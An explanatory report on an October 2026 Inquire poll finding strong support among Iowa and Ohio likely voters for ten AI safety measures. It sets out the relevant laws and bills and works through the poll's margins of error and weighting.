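# The October 2026 Iowa and Ohio Poll on AI Safety Measures

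## What is the Iowa and Ohio poll, and why was it taken?

In October 2026, a Republican polling firm asked likely voters in Iowa and Ohio about ten proposed rules on artificial intelligence (AI), and each proposal had at least 73% support in both states. In each state, 67% also wanted the United States to adopt reasonable safety rules for AI, even if that meant the country would not always lead the world in the technology.

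The firm is called Inquire, and Rob Schmidt, a Republican pollster, runs it. Between 19 and 22 October it interviewed 501 likely voters in Iowa and 504 in Ohio. Likely voters were people the firm judged likely to vote in the 3 November elections. The ten AI safety measures include government testing of AI models before their release, stronger parental controls and a requirement that chatbots disclose that they are AI. Republicans were defending a Senate seat in both states.

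### How the result became public

Inquire reported the results in a memo dated 27 October, five days after the last interviews and one week before election day. Ashley Gold, a reporter at the news site Semafor, was the first to publish the story, on 29 October. The technology site The Next Web published an article by Ana-Maria Stanciuc a day later. The account of the poll here is based on that article, *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026), which reports the memo's contents.

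A polling memo is a pollster's short summary and interpretation of selected results. Campaigns and interest groups often release such memos to make a case. Roll Call's *Curbelo Ahead in DCCC Poll of Florida’s 26th District* (2018) describes one from the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, which works to elect Democrats to the House of Representatives. The committee published the memo even though its own candidate was behind, stressing that she had been "largely unknown" when the pollster called. Democrats hoped the poll would show that she could win people over once they knew her. A memo like this can be accurate, but the people who release it choose which numbers to include and how to interpret them, so it helps to consider the numbers and the advice separately.

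Inquire also gave advice in its memo, writing that "candidates who champion common-sense safety measures stand to benefit" and that those who oppose them risk a backlash.

### Why two Senate seats mattered

Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's four-year term. Voters choose all 435 members of the House of Representatives and about a third of the 100 senators. The results determine which party controls each chamber for the next two years, and the controlling party decides which bills reach a vote and who chairs the committees. Any federal law on AI has to pass both chambers.

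Republicans held 22 of the 35 Senate seats up for election in 2026. Before the election, the Senate had 53 Republicans, 45 Democrats and two independents who caucused with the Democrats. Democrats needed a net gain of four seats to win control, because Vice President JD Vance, a Republican, would break ties in a 50–50 Senate.

Maine and North Carolina were the Democrats' obvious targets because they were the only states with a Republican Senate seat up for election where the 2024 presidential margin was under ten points. Any further gain had to come from a state that Donald Trump had carried by at least ten points, such as Iowa or Ohio. Early in the year, forecasters did not think Democrats could take the Senate even if everything went well for them. That forecast would hold if Republicans kept seats like those in Iowa and Ohio.

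The Iowa seat was open because Republican Joni Ernst was retiring. Ohio held a special election for the seat Vance had given up to become vice president, and Jon Husted, the Republican appointed to fill it, was running to keep it.

By late summer neither Republicans nor the press treated Iowa as a safe Republican seat. On 24 August Crilly (2026) reported in *Iowa focus group's warning to Republicans* that the party could lose the Senate because tariffs were hurting farms. In mid-October Skinner (2026), in *Josh Turek is winning over Iowa Trump voters*, counted the race among the most competitive of the year. She cited a YouGov survey with the Democrat, Josh Turek, at 47% and the Republican, Ashley Hinson, at 46%, and an earlier Suffolk University survey with Turek four points ahead. Democrats later won both the Iowa and Ohio seats.

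The races were close in good part because of Trump's standing. Navigator Research's *Expanding the Battleground* (2026) reports a late-August survey of likely voters in Alaska, Iowa, Ohio and Texas, states that Trump had won by an average of 13 points. By then, a majority had an unfavourable opinion of him. Respondents most often chose inflation and the cost of living (48%) and government corruption (47%) as the issues Congress should put first, followed by jobs, healthcare and government spending. AI was not among the leading answers, which is a reason for caution about a memo's claim that candidates will be rewarded for their position on it.

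### Where AI rules stood in October 2026

A week before the election, the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI, according to *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an unsigned Addicting Info explainer dated 26 October. States had written their own laws, and the White House wanted them to stop.

Much of the argument in Washington was about preemption. A federal law or policy preempts state law when it overrides existing state laws on a subject or bars states from acting on it. Preemption would give AI companies one set of rules instead of many, but for people who want strict rules, it carries the risk that Congress removes the state laws and puts little in their place.

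The Trump administration had pressed states directly, telling Republican-governed Utah in a memo of 12 February that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI bill it called "unfixable" (White House, *Opposition to Utah HB 286*, 2026). Even so, states were increasingly regulating AI by mid-June, six months after Trump had warned them not to, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

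On 4 June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte of California and the Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, also proposed preemption, in a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). It had support from both parties, but a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

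By September, lawmakers had become more broadly willing to regulate AI development, though this might take time, according to McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Twelve days after that article, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the Senate was entering its last week before the midterms, and that the only step Congress could plausibly take by then was a weak measure on the electricity costs that AI imposes on consumers. So when Inquire began interviewing Iowans and Ohioans on 19 October, it was asking about national rules that Congress had debated for months but not passed.

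### AI in the news that autumn

The same News From The States report described warnings that AI threatened humanity's survival. The news also covered more ordinary complaints about power bills and about data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Stanciuc also reported that the AFL-CIO, the country's biggest federation of unions, was writing its own AI bill.

Pollsters asked about AI again and again in the weeks before Inquire did:

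- On 15 September Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported that voters in a New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI. It was the only area in that poll with good news for Republicans.
- On 16 September Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported a poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast.
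- On 1 October Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) described a national survey in which a vast majority favoured making AI companies meet independent safety benchmarks.
- On 8 October a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research put the share of Americans who think AI is developing too fast at 64%, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

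Given that background, high support for safety rules in Iowa and Ohio was not very surprising. Inquire added a Republican pollster's name, a focus on two states that Republicans had to defend, and a list of specific measures.

Inquire's reasons for taking the poll are harder to establish because its memo does not identify who paid. The choice of states and the advice to candidates suggest that the firm or its client wanted Republicans in close races to stop treating AI rules as a Democratic cause. The New York Times/Siena result would have given those Republicans a reason to listen, since a party with a small lead on an issue can lose that lead. The timing fits this explanation less well, because a memo released a week before election day comes too late for most campaigns to build a message on it. Inquire may have been writing at least partly for the people who would make AI policy in the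 next Congress, though both explanations are inferences.

### Terms for reading the figures

**Likely voter.** Many people who answer a poll will not vote, especially in midterms, when turnout is lower than in presidential elections, so pollsters try to identify likely voters from people's own answers, their voting records or both. Counting only likely voters can change a result a great deal. In a national survey in July, Marquette Law School (2026) classed 573 respondents as likely voters and 503 as less likely to vote. On one question, 62% of the likely voters gave the first of four answers, compared with 20% of the others. Inquire's percentages describe only likely voters, and the full adult population of Iowa or Ohio might have answered differently.

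**Toplines** are a poll's overall results for each question. In YouGov's toplines for its October survey of Iowa, *Iowa General Election 2026* (2026), 29% of likely voters strongly approved of Trump's performance as president and 49% strongly disapproved. **Crosstabs** break the same answers down by group, such as party, age or religion. With both, an outsider can check whether a pollster's summary is fair, whereas a memo gives only the results its writer selected. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), on a February survey of likely voters in eight states including Iowa and Ohio, links to full toplines and crosstabs.

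Inquire gave a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points in each state, which allows for chance differences in who is sampled. If the firm repeated its Iowa survey many times, each with a new random sample of about 500 likely voters, about 95% of the results would, by the usual convention, fall within 4.4 points of the true share. The 67% who put safety measures ahead of always being first could therefore reflect a true share anywhere from about 63% to 71%.

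The margin of error depends on how many people the pollster interviews and very little on how many voters there are. The 2018 Florida poll, which had 500 respondents in a single congressional district, also had a margin of 4.4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many interviews. Navigator Research reports a margin of 2.0 points for its 2,400 respondents in four states, and the same calculation gives 4.0 points for the 600 in each state. Results for Republicans alone, or any other subgroup, are likewise less certain than results for the whole sample.

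An **opt-in panel** is a pool of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, often for a small reward. Many online surveys use these panels instead of the textbook method, in which a pollster draws names or telephone numbers at random so that every voter has a known chance of selection. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 2,000 Iowans conducted in May and June by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, took its respondents from several opt-in panels, including Cint, Dynata and Prodege.

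People who join a panel may differ from those who don't, so pollsters weight the answers, counting some respondents more than others until the sample resembles the electorate. The AI Policy Institute, which also surveyed over web panels, weighted by gender, race, education, age and the 2024 presidential result, and took account of whether respondents had passed attention checks. Weighting can correct only for traits that the pollster measures. If panel members are more comfortable with technology than other people of the same age and education, their answers about AI may still be skewed, and the margin of error does not account for that.

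## What would the measures require, and which are already law?

Stanciuc names six of the ten measures: keeping the most dangerous AI out of enemy hands, government testing before release, stronger parental controls, a requirement that chatbots disclose that they are AI, and bans on chatbot relationships with minors and on self-harm instructions. By late 2026 those six were at different stages. Federal rules already restricted exports of advanced AI chips. Iowa had passed a chatbot law that applies from July 2027, while Ohio's most similar bill was still in a House committee at its last recorded hearing. No federal statute required companies to submit new models for government testing before release.

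A proposal such as government safety testing could become several quite different laws, depending on who runs the tests and what happens when a model fails. The statutes, orders and bills that officials had already written are the best guide to what each measure would involve.

### Keeping dangerous AI out of enemy hands

This measure was the most popular of the ten in both states, and it is also the one Iowa and Ohio can do least about themselves, because foreign trade is a federal matter. The federal government has two things to guard, chips and model weights. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs. Model weights are the files of numbers that hold a trained model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's permission or safeguards.

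Export controls mainly cover chips. A company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to ship chips above a set performance level to China or certain other countries. The department introduced the main rules for China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Exporters have to find out who the buyer is and what the chips are for, and the department can refuse licences, inspect buyers abroad and penalise violators. Enforcement gets harder once a chip has left the country, because a buyer in a permitted country can resell it.

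Critics say the controls cost American firms sales and give Chinese firms a reason to develop their own chips. Supporters answer that China is trying to do that anyway, and that a shortage of chips limits how many advanced models it can train and run in the meantime. US policy has moved between these positions. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip that the rules had kept out of China, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. A voter who wants to keep dangerous AI from enemies could support or oppose such sales.

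Protecting the weights falls mostly to the companies. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended export controls to the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, Trump directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry to secure data centres and advanced AI. This work could include information sharing, joint testing and technical support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by Congress's research staff.

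A stricter law could set minimum security standards for anyone who holds the weights of a very capable model, with inspections to check compliance. Developers would bear the cost, and the law would not cover models whose weights a developer publishes for anyone to download. A ban on publishing weights would cover those models, but it would also hurt the researchers and small firms that rely on them. Congress could spare most of them by limiting the ban to the most capable models, but it would then need a way to measure capability.

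### Government testing before release

Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities or faults before the public can use it. Testers might see how well a model finds and exploits weaknesses in software, or whether it gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does most of the federal government's testing.

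CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cover research and the evaluation of models before deployment. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some leading developers.

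On 2 June 2026 Trump added a second voluntary arrangement, Executive Order 14409. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out these steps:

1. National security agencies develop classified tests of how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
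2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that standard.
3. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government may work together to choose those partners.

A company can decline at any point, and the order cannot be used as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Before the order was final, some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, Tech Policy Press reported.

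The scheme's threshold is based on cyber capabilities, so a model could fall below it and still be dangerous in biology. The Congressional Research Service adds that major developers might decline to take part, that officials might define covered models too narrowly, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems would also give hackers a new target, which works against the aim of keeping AI from enemies.

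Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the arrangement works. The White House finalised the framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that around the start of November, despite a September agreement, the administration declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them.

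The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects more specifically that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, should assess the standards because these centres do not depend on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

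CAISI's independence came into question soon after the election. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on 8 November that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story refers to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently a new name for CAISI.

Stanciuc describes Inquire's measure only as government safety testing before deployment. That description fits both the existing voluntary programmes and a law that lets officials stop a release. A mandatory system would need a duty to submit models, a standard for failure, a penalty for releasing a model anyway and a way to appeal, all of which the current arrangements lack.

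Senate negotiators were working on such a law in September. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters, that their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The negotiators were Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

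Opponents of mandatory testing fear that it would delay useful products and turn a technical judgement into a political one. Trump makes a broader argument in his order, crediting American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to impose burdensome regulation. The Senate draft partly addresses these concerns by covering only the most capable models. Reuters named just three US companies that have them: Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The right to go to court would also limit political misuse, though a company might lose months waiting for a ruling.

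The current system is also less voluntary in practice than the June order suggests. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. If officials can already do that, a statute could help by specifying when they may do it and how a company can contest it.

A House bill takes a less direct approach. In July Jay Obernolte, a co-author of the June preemption draft, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (*FRONTIER Act*; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), his Democratic partner on the June draft, developers of frontier models would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities, intended uses and risks by the time they release it, and report serious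 safety incidents to the government. Federal officials would license independent organisations to verify the work of the largest developers. Each violation could bring a penalty of up to $1 million per day.

Several states acted before Congress did. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. Illinois passed a safety bill shortly before the June draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California's law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require government approval before release. Iowa's new law covers chatbot services and does not require testing. In Ohio, a Republican sponsor of the main chatbot bill has said the bill does not target research and development.

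### Making chatbots disclose that they are AI

Iowa's legislature has gone further on chatbots than on anything else on the poll's list. Governor Kim Reynolds signed Senate File 2417 in the spring of 2026 (Office of the Governor of Iowa, 2026). Iowa Public Radio's *AI safeguards for minors bill awaits governor’s signature* (2026) reported that Republican Representative Austin Harris had pointed to past cases of people harming themselves.

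The Iowa Legislature's *Senate File 2417* applies to the "operator", meaning whoever develops a conversational AI service and makes it available to the public. The operator must tell minors that they are dealing with AI, either by keeping a disclaimer permanently on the screen or by showing one at the start of each interaction and again at least every three hours. For everyone else, the operator must show a permanent disclaimer or repeat one every three hours, but only if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human.

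This is one of the easier rules to check, since an investigator can open the app and look. The exemptions are broader than many voters might expect, however. The Iowa law does not cover:

- customer service bots that help people buy a business's goods or services;
- voice assistants on widely available consumer devices;
- tools that deal with a narrow topic;
- chat features inside software that has some other main purpose.

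Someone in Des Moines who argues with an airline's chatbot about a refund may therefore get no disclosure at all under this law.

A label can also fail to change how people behave. Many users of companion chatbots know they are talking to software and become attached anyway. The case for disclosure is that it is easy to provide and prevents outright deception. Iowa also requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from claiming to be human or sentient.

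The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would require chatbots nationwide to disclose that they are AI. It had not become law by the midterms.

### Parental controls

Iowa requires operators to offer minors tools for managing their privacy and account settings. Operators must also offer these tools to parents of children under 13. For parents of teenagers, they must do so "as appropriate based on relevant risks", which leaves companies considerable discretion.

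The Iowa law defines a "minor" as someone the operator knows, or is reasonably certain, is under 18, and it does not require operators to find out users' ages. A 12-year-old who enters a false date of birth may therefore get none of the law's protections for minors. Requiring proof of age would help, but adults would then have to prove their age too, often by giving a company an identity document or a face scan.

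Iowa's legislators have accepted that trade-off for pornography. On 1 June, Governor Reynolds signed House File 864, which requires "reasonable age verification" on sites and apps with pornographic material, according to the governor's office. The law also forbids operators from keeping or selling the identifying information. Bills on parental consent for social media accounts and on age checks in app stores passed neither chamber in 2026.

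A 2023 Ohio law required social media companies to get parental consent before children under 16 could open accounts. In April 2025, a federal judge ruled that the law violated the constitutional right to free speech. Rules for chatbots could face similar legal challenges. Giving parents optional tools, as Iowa does, is easier to defend than requiring their consent for access.

Ohio's appointed senator, Jon Husted, proposed federal rules in his CHAT Act 2.0 for companion chatbots, which simulate conversation and often friendship or romance. According to a press release on Capitol Releases, the bill sets tiers of restrictions based on a chatbot's risk level. It exempts customer service and video game bots in response to industry concerns, and adds data privacy protections in line with existing federal law on children's privacy.

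### Chatbot relationships with minors

Stanciuc describes this measure as a ban on chatbot relationships with minors. Iowa's law lets minors use companion chatbots but requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to stop a service from producing sexual images for minors, telling them to engage in sexual conduct or sexually objectifying them. Operators must also take reasonable measures against statements that simulate romance or emotional dependence on a minor, and against role-play of a romance between an adult and a minor. They may not give minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep them using the service.

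The wording on romance may leave a loophole. The Iowa Legislature listed simulated romance among the statements that "would lead a reasonable individual to believe" they are dealing with a human. A company could argue that a flirtatious chatbot clearly labeled as AI misleads nobody, so the rule doesn't cover it. The attorney general could answer that the law explicitly lists romantic statements. The state's implementing rules or a court will probably have to settle the question.

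*House File 2715*, an Iowa House committee bill from the same year, was narrower than Senate File 2417. It defined an "AI companion" as a public chatbot designed to simulate a human-like romantic or emotional bond. A company could avoid that definition by marketing the same chatbot as a general assistant. Senate File 2417 covers general chatbots too, so what a company calls its product matters less.

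The federal GUARD Act, which comes closest to a real ban, would bar companies from providing AI companions to minors, require them to verify users' ages and allow fines of up to $100,000. Critics of such bans worry that lonely teenagers would lose something they find helpful or move to services that ignore American law. The bill's supporters reply that a product designed to keep a child emotionally attached is a poor remedy for loneliness.

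### Self-harm instructions

Iowa's rule on self-harm protects adults as well as children. Operators must adopt a protocol for responding when a user raises suicide or self-harm, including reasonable efforts to refer the person to a crisis service. They also may not deliberately program a chatbot to present itself as a provider of professional mental health care. These requirements don't ban chatbots from giving self-harm instructions, as the measure in the poll would. A company could follow a good protocol and still run a chatbot that sometimes gives dangerous advice.

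Ohio's House Bill 524 would penalise AI companies whose chatbots promote suicide, self-harm or harm to others, according to a news article on the Ohio House of Representatives website. The attorney general could investigate, order a company to stop and sue for up to $50,000 per violation. The two lead sponsors are Christine Cockley, a Democrat, and Ty Mathews, a Republican. Cockley said that teenagers who turned to chatbots for companionship had received encouragement for suicidal thoughts instead of help. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, lists 20 sponsors, 16 of them Democrats, and lists the bill's last action as a fourth committee hearing on 24 March 2026.

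The bill's difficulty is deciding what counts as promoting harm. Ron Ferguson, a Republican on the Ohio committee, supported the idea but was uneasy about the attorney general's power to open investigations. "I'm a little worried as to what the bar could be," he said in another article from the Ohio House of Representatives. A company should presumably not be prosecuted because its chatbot discusses suicide in a novel or explains the dangers of an overdose to a nurse. Cockley and Mathews said they were open to changing the wording, and Mathews argued that a company is liable if its product causes self-harm. The sponsors see their proposal as an extension of House Bill 469, which would declare that AI systems cannot be legal persons, partly from a fear that personhood would make it easier for companies to escape responsibility.

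The laws and bills also differ in who can enforce them and how much a violation costs:

| Law or bill | Stage | Who can sue | Financial penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa Senate File 2417 | Applies from 1 July 2027 | Attorney general | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater; the $1,000 penalties stop at $500,000 per operator |
| Ohio House Bill 524 | In House committee, March 2026 | Attorney general | Up to $50,000 per violation |
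| California Senate Bill 243 | In force since January 2026 | People harmed by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York companion chatbot law | In force since November 2025 | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 per day |

An operator reaches Iowa's ceiling on fines after 500 violations, which could happen very quickly at a popular service. For a large company, a court order to change the product may be a greater threat than the fine. An opinion article in News From The States calls Senate File 2417 a good start that needs strengthening. Its author helped draft Iowa's first AI laws in 2024, which punished people who made fake sexual images. The new law is the state's first to regulate AI services directly.

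### What preemption would do to these laws

Federal action may determine whether Iowa's law survives. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump instead used an executive order to set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The department later joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury.

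An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The administration has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or persuade Congress to pass a new statute. The December order directed officials to draft a federal law that would override many state rules but leave lawful state child protections in place. That exception favours most of Iowa's law, although the disclosure rule for adults and the suicide protocol are harder to describe as child protection.

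The proposals in Congress would affect state laws differently. The House draft from June would suspend only state laws on the development of AI, not those on its use or deployment, according to Roll Call. This would put California's rules for frontier developers at risk, while Iowa's rules would probably stand because they govern a service offered to the public. An operator might still argue that preventing a chatbot from making certain statements requires changing how the company trains the model, and that this counts as development.

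The FRONTIER Act narrowed the override further. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent auditing of AI, praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement on Capitol Releases. Stan reported that the Senate negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws, but its text had not been published, so nobody could say whether it would spare chatbot laws. These were among dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

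### Why the ten measures do not stand or fall together

The chatbot rules are consumer protection for products that families already use, and legislators can write them much as they write rules for toys or medicines. Export controls and the protection of model weights are national security policy, and most of the burden falls on chipmakers, AI developers and foreign buyers. Mandatory testing with a power to block releases would let the government control what a few companies build and sell, including models that nobody has yet shown to be harmful.

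A person can reasonably support one of these measures and oppose another. Iowa's Republican-led legislature passed a chatbot law that does not cover frontier testing. In Ohio, Mathews sponsors penalties for harmful chatbots but promises not to interfere with research. The Trump administration wants to keep American AI from adversaries and has ruled out licensing models under its June order. A senator can therefore learn very little from high support for parental controls about how voters would react to a federal agency that delayed a popular product for six months. The result for government testing is more relevant, but voters may have had in mind either a voluntary check or a power to stop the release.

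## How precise are the figures, and what was not disclosed?

Sampling error could not have produced the majorities for the ten AI safety measures, but it could easily have produced most of the smaller gaps in the poll, such as those between Iowa and Ohio. The published margin of error is probably too small. Inquire did not name the poll's sponsor.

### Where the 4.4 points come from

Pollsters usually calculate the margin of error for a percentage like this:

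margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of people interviewed, and p is the share who gave a particular answer, written as a decimal. The square root is the standard error, which measures how much a random sample's result typically differs from the true share. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level.

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, so pollsters use 0.5 to get a single margin wide enough for every question. For the 501 interviews in Iowa, 0.25 divided by 501 is 0.000499. Its square root is 0.0223, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 4.38 percentage points. The same calculation for the 504 interviews in Ohio gives 4.37. Both round to the 4.4 that Inquire published.

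The margin of error is smaller for more lopsided results. It is 2.1 points for the finding that 94% of Iowans wanted to keep dangerous AI out of enemy hands, and 3.9 points for a measure with 73% support.

### What weighting adds

The formula is correct for a simple random sample, in which every voter has the same chance of selection and every answer counts equally. Weighting the answers makes the figures less stable, because a few people with large weights can move the result. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and other design features increase the variance, which is the square of the standard error. The margin is therefore multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

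If a pollster gave half the respondents a weight of 1.5 and the other half 0.5, the unequal weights would make the results less precise. A common approximation of this effect, from the statistician Leslie Kish, is the average squared weight divided by the square of the average weight. That is 1.25 here, so 501 interviews would be about as precise as 400 from a simple random sample.

Even allowing for rounding, Inquire's margin of 4.4 points is consistent with a design effect of at most about 1.03, so either the sample needed hardly any weighting or the firm left weighting out of the margin. Pollsters commonly leave it out. Navigator Research gives the simple margin for its four-state survey, and Cook Political Report's *Battleground Districts Methodology Resource* (2026) does the same for a survey of competitive House districts.

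Other pollsters do allow for design effects. Cluverius and Castro Cornejo (2025), in *National Survey of Likely Voters*, state that their margin includes them. When a poll doesn't publish its design effect, anyone can estimate it by dividing the published margin by the one from the simple formula and squaring the result. The Program for Public Consultation gives a margin of 4.6 points for 600 people in Ohio, where the simple formula gives 4.0, which implies a design effect of about 1.3. *AI Toplines* (2026), a June survey by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), has a margin of 4.2 points for 1,007 likely voters, which implies about 1.85. Franklin (2024) documents a Wisconsin poll of 848 likely voters with the same margin that Inquire gives for 501.

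The last column of this table shows what Inquire's margin in Iowa would be with each survey's design effect:

| Survey | People | Published margin | Simple margin | Implied design effect | Inquire's margin with that factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook Political Report | 1,029 | 3.06 | 3.06 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Navigator Research | 2,400 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Cluverius and Castro Cornejo | 1,000 | 3.47 | 3.10 | 1.25 | 4.9 |
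| Program for Public Consultation, Ohio | 600 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| Franklin | 848 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| AIPI, June | 1,007 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 1.85 | 6.0 |
| *Iowa General Election 2026* | 2,020 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 6.2 |

The closest match in size is an Iowa survey by the Program for Public Consultation, which polled 500 people in each of the state's four congressional districts and gave margins of 5.5 to 6.0 points. If Inquire weighted its data as heavily as most of these pollsters did, its real margin was probably 5 to 6 points.

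### Which findings survive a wider margin

All the majorities remain above 50% after allowing for the margin of error. With a design effect of 1.85, the margin for a measure with 73% support is 5.3 points, so true support could be as low as 68%. By the same calculation, the 67% who wanted reasonable safety measures even if the United States is not always first could be as low as 61%.

Differences between the two states have a larger margin of error than either state's own figures, because they combine the errors of both samples. Government testing had 85% support in Iowa and 87% in Ohio. The margin of error on that two-point gap is 4.3 points before any allowance for weighting, so the poll cannot show that Ohioans support testing more than Iowans do. Support for making chatbots disclose that they are AI was 81% in Iowa and 85% in Ohio, a gap that is also within its margin of 4.6 points. Every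 other difference between the states on the measures that Stanciuc names is within its margin too.

The ranking of the measures is only roughly reliable. Keeping AI from enemies clearly had more support than the two lowest measures, bans on chatbot relationships with minors and on self-harm instructions, but measures close together in the ranking could easily be in the wrong order. In Ohio, keeping AI from enemies and parental controls both had 93% support.

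Leads need a different formula. If one answer has share a and another has share b in the same sample, the margin on the gap between them is:

margin on the lead = 1.96 × √((a + b − (a − b)²) / n)

The margin of error on a lead is often nearly twice the margin on a single percentage, because a sample with too many people on one side usually has too few on the other. In Ohio, 43% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 39% trusted Democrats more. The margin on that four-point lead is 7.9 points, so either party could actually be ahead.

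Inquire also had voters choose between reasonable safety measures, even if the United States is not always first in AI, and putting innovation first with fewer regulations. Safety measures won by 67% to 24% in Iowa and by 67% to 26% in Ohio. For results among Republicans, the calculation also needs the number of Republicans interviewed, which Stanciuc does not give. Two hundred in each state is a reasonable assumption. In its August survey of neighbouring Wisconsin, the Marquette Law School Poll found that 36% of the sample were Republicans, or 46% with independents who lean Republican, which would mean about 180 to 230 people in a sample of 500. On that assumption, the margins come out as follows:

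| Finding | Lead | Simple margin on the lead | With a design effect of 1.3 | With a design effect of 1.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measures over innovation first, all Iowa voters | 43 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 |
| Republicans over Democrats on trust, all Ohio voters | 4 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 10.7 |
| Safety measures over fewer regulations, Iowa Republicans | 11 | 13.0 | 14.8 | 17.7 |
| Safety measures over fewer regulations, Ohio Republicans | 18 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 18.0 |

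Iowa's Republicans chose safety measures by 50% to 39%. That lead is probably real, but the poll can't rule out a tie. Inquire would have needed to poll about 280 Iowa Republicans for an 11-point lead to exceed even the simple margin. The 18-point lead among Ohio's Republicans is clear unless the design effect was as large as AIPI's, in which case it is borderline.

The average lead among Republicans across the two states was 14.5 points, with a simple margin of error of 9.3 points, or 12.6 at the larger design effect. The evidence that Republicans in the two states combined prefer safety measures is therefore stronger than the evidence for Iowa Republicans alone.

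### Who was reached, and who answered

Interviewing more people narrows the margin of error, but it doesn't correct for the kinds of people a poll misses or those who don't respond.

Stanciuc does not report how Inquire contacted voters. The firm could have telephoned them, texted them a link to an online questionnaire, or bought responses from an opt-in panel. Some pollsters combine methods. For its July survey of Wisconsin, the Marquette Law School Poll drew 621 people from the state's voter registration list and 217 from a panel recruited through randomly chosen postal addresses. It interviewed 782 online and 56 by telephone.

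If Inquire used an opt-in panel, even a corrected margin of error would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows each voter's chance of taking part. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the profession's main body in the United States, says in *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) that pollsters who use such samples should give a measure of precision only if they explain the statistical model behind it and how they checked its assumptions.

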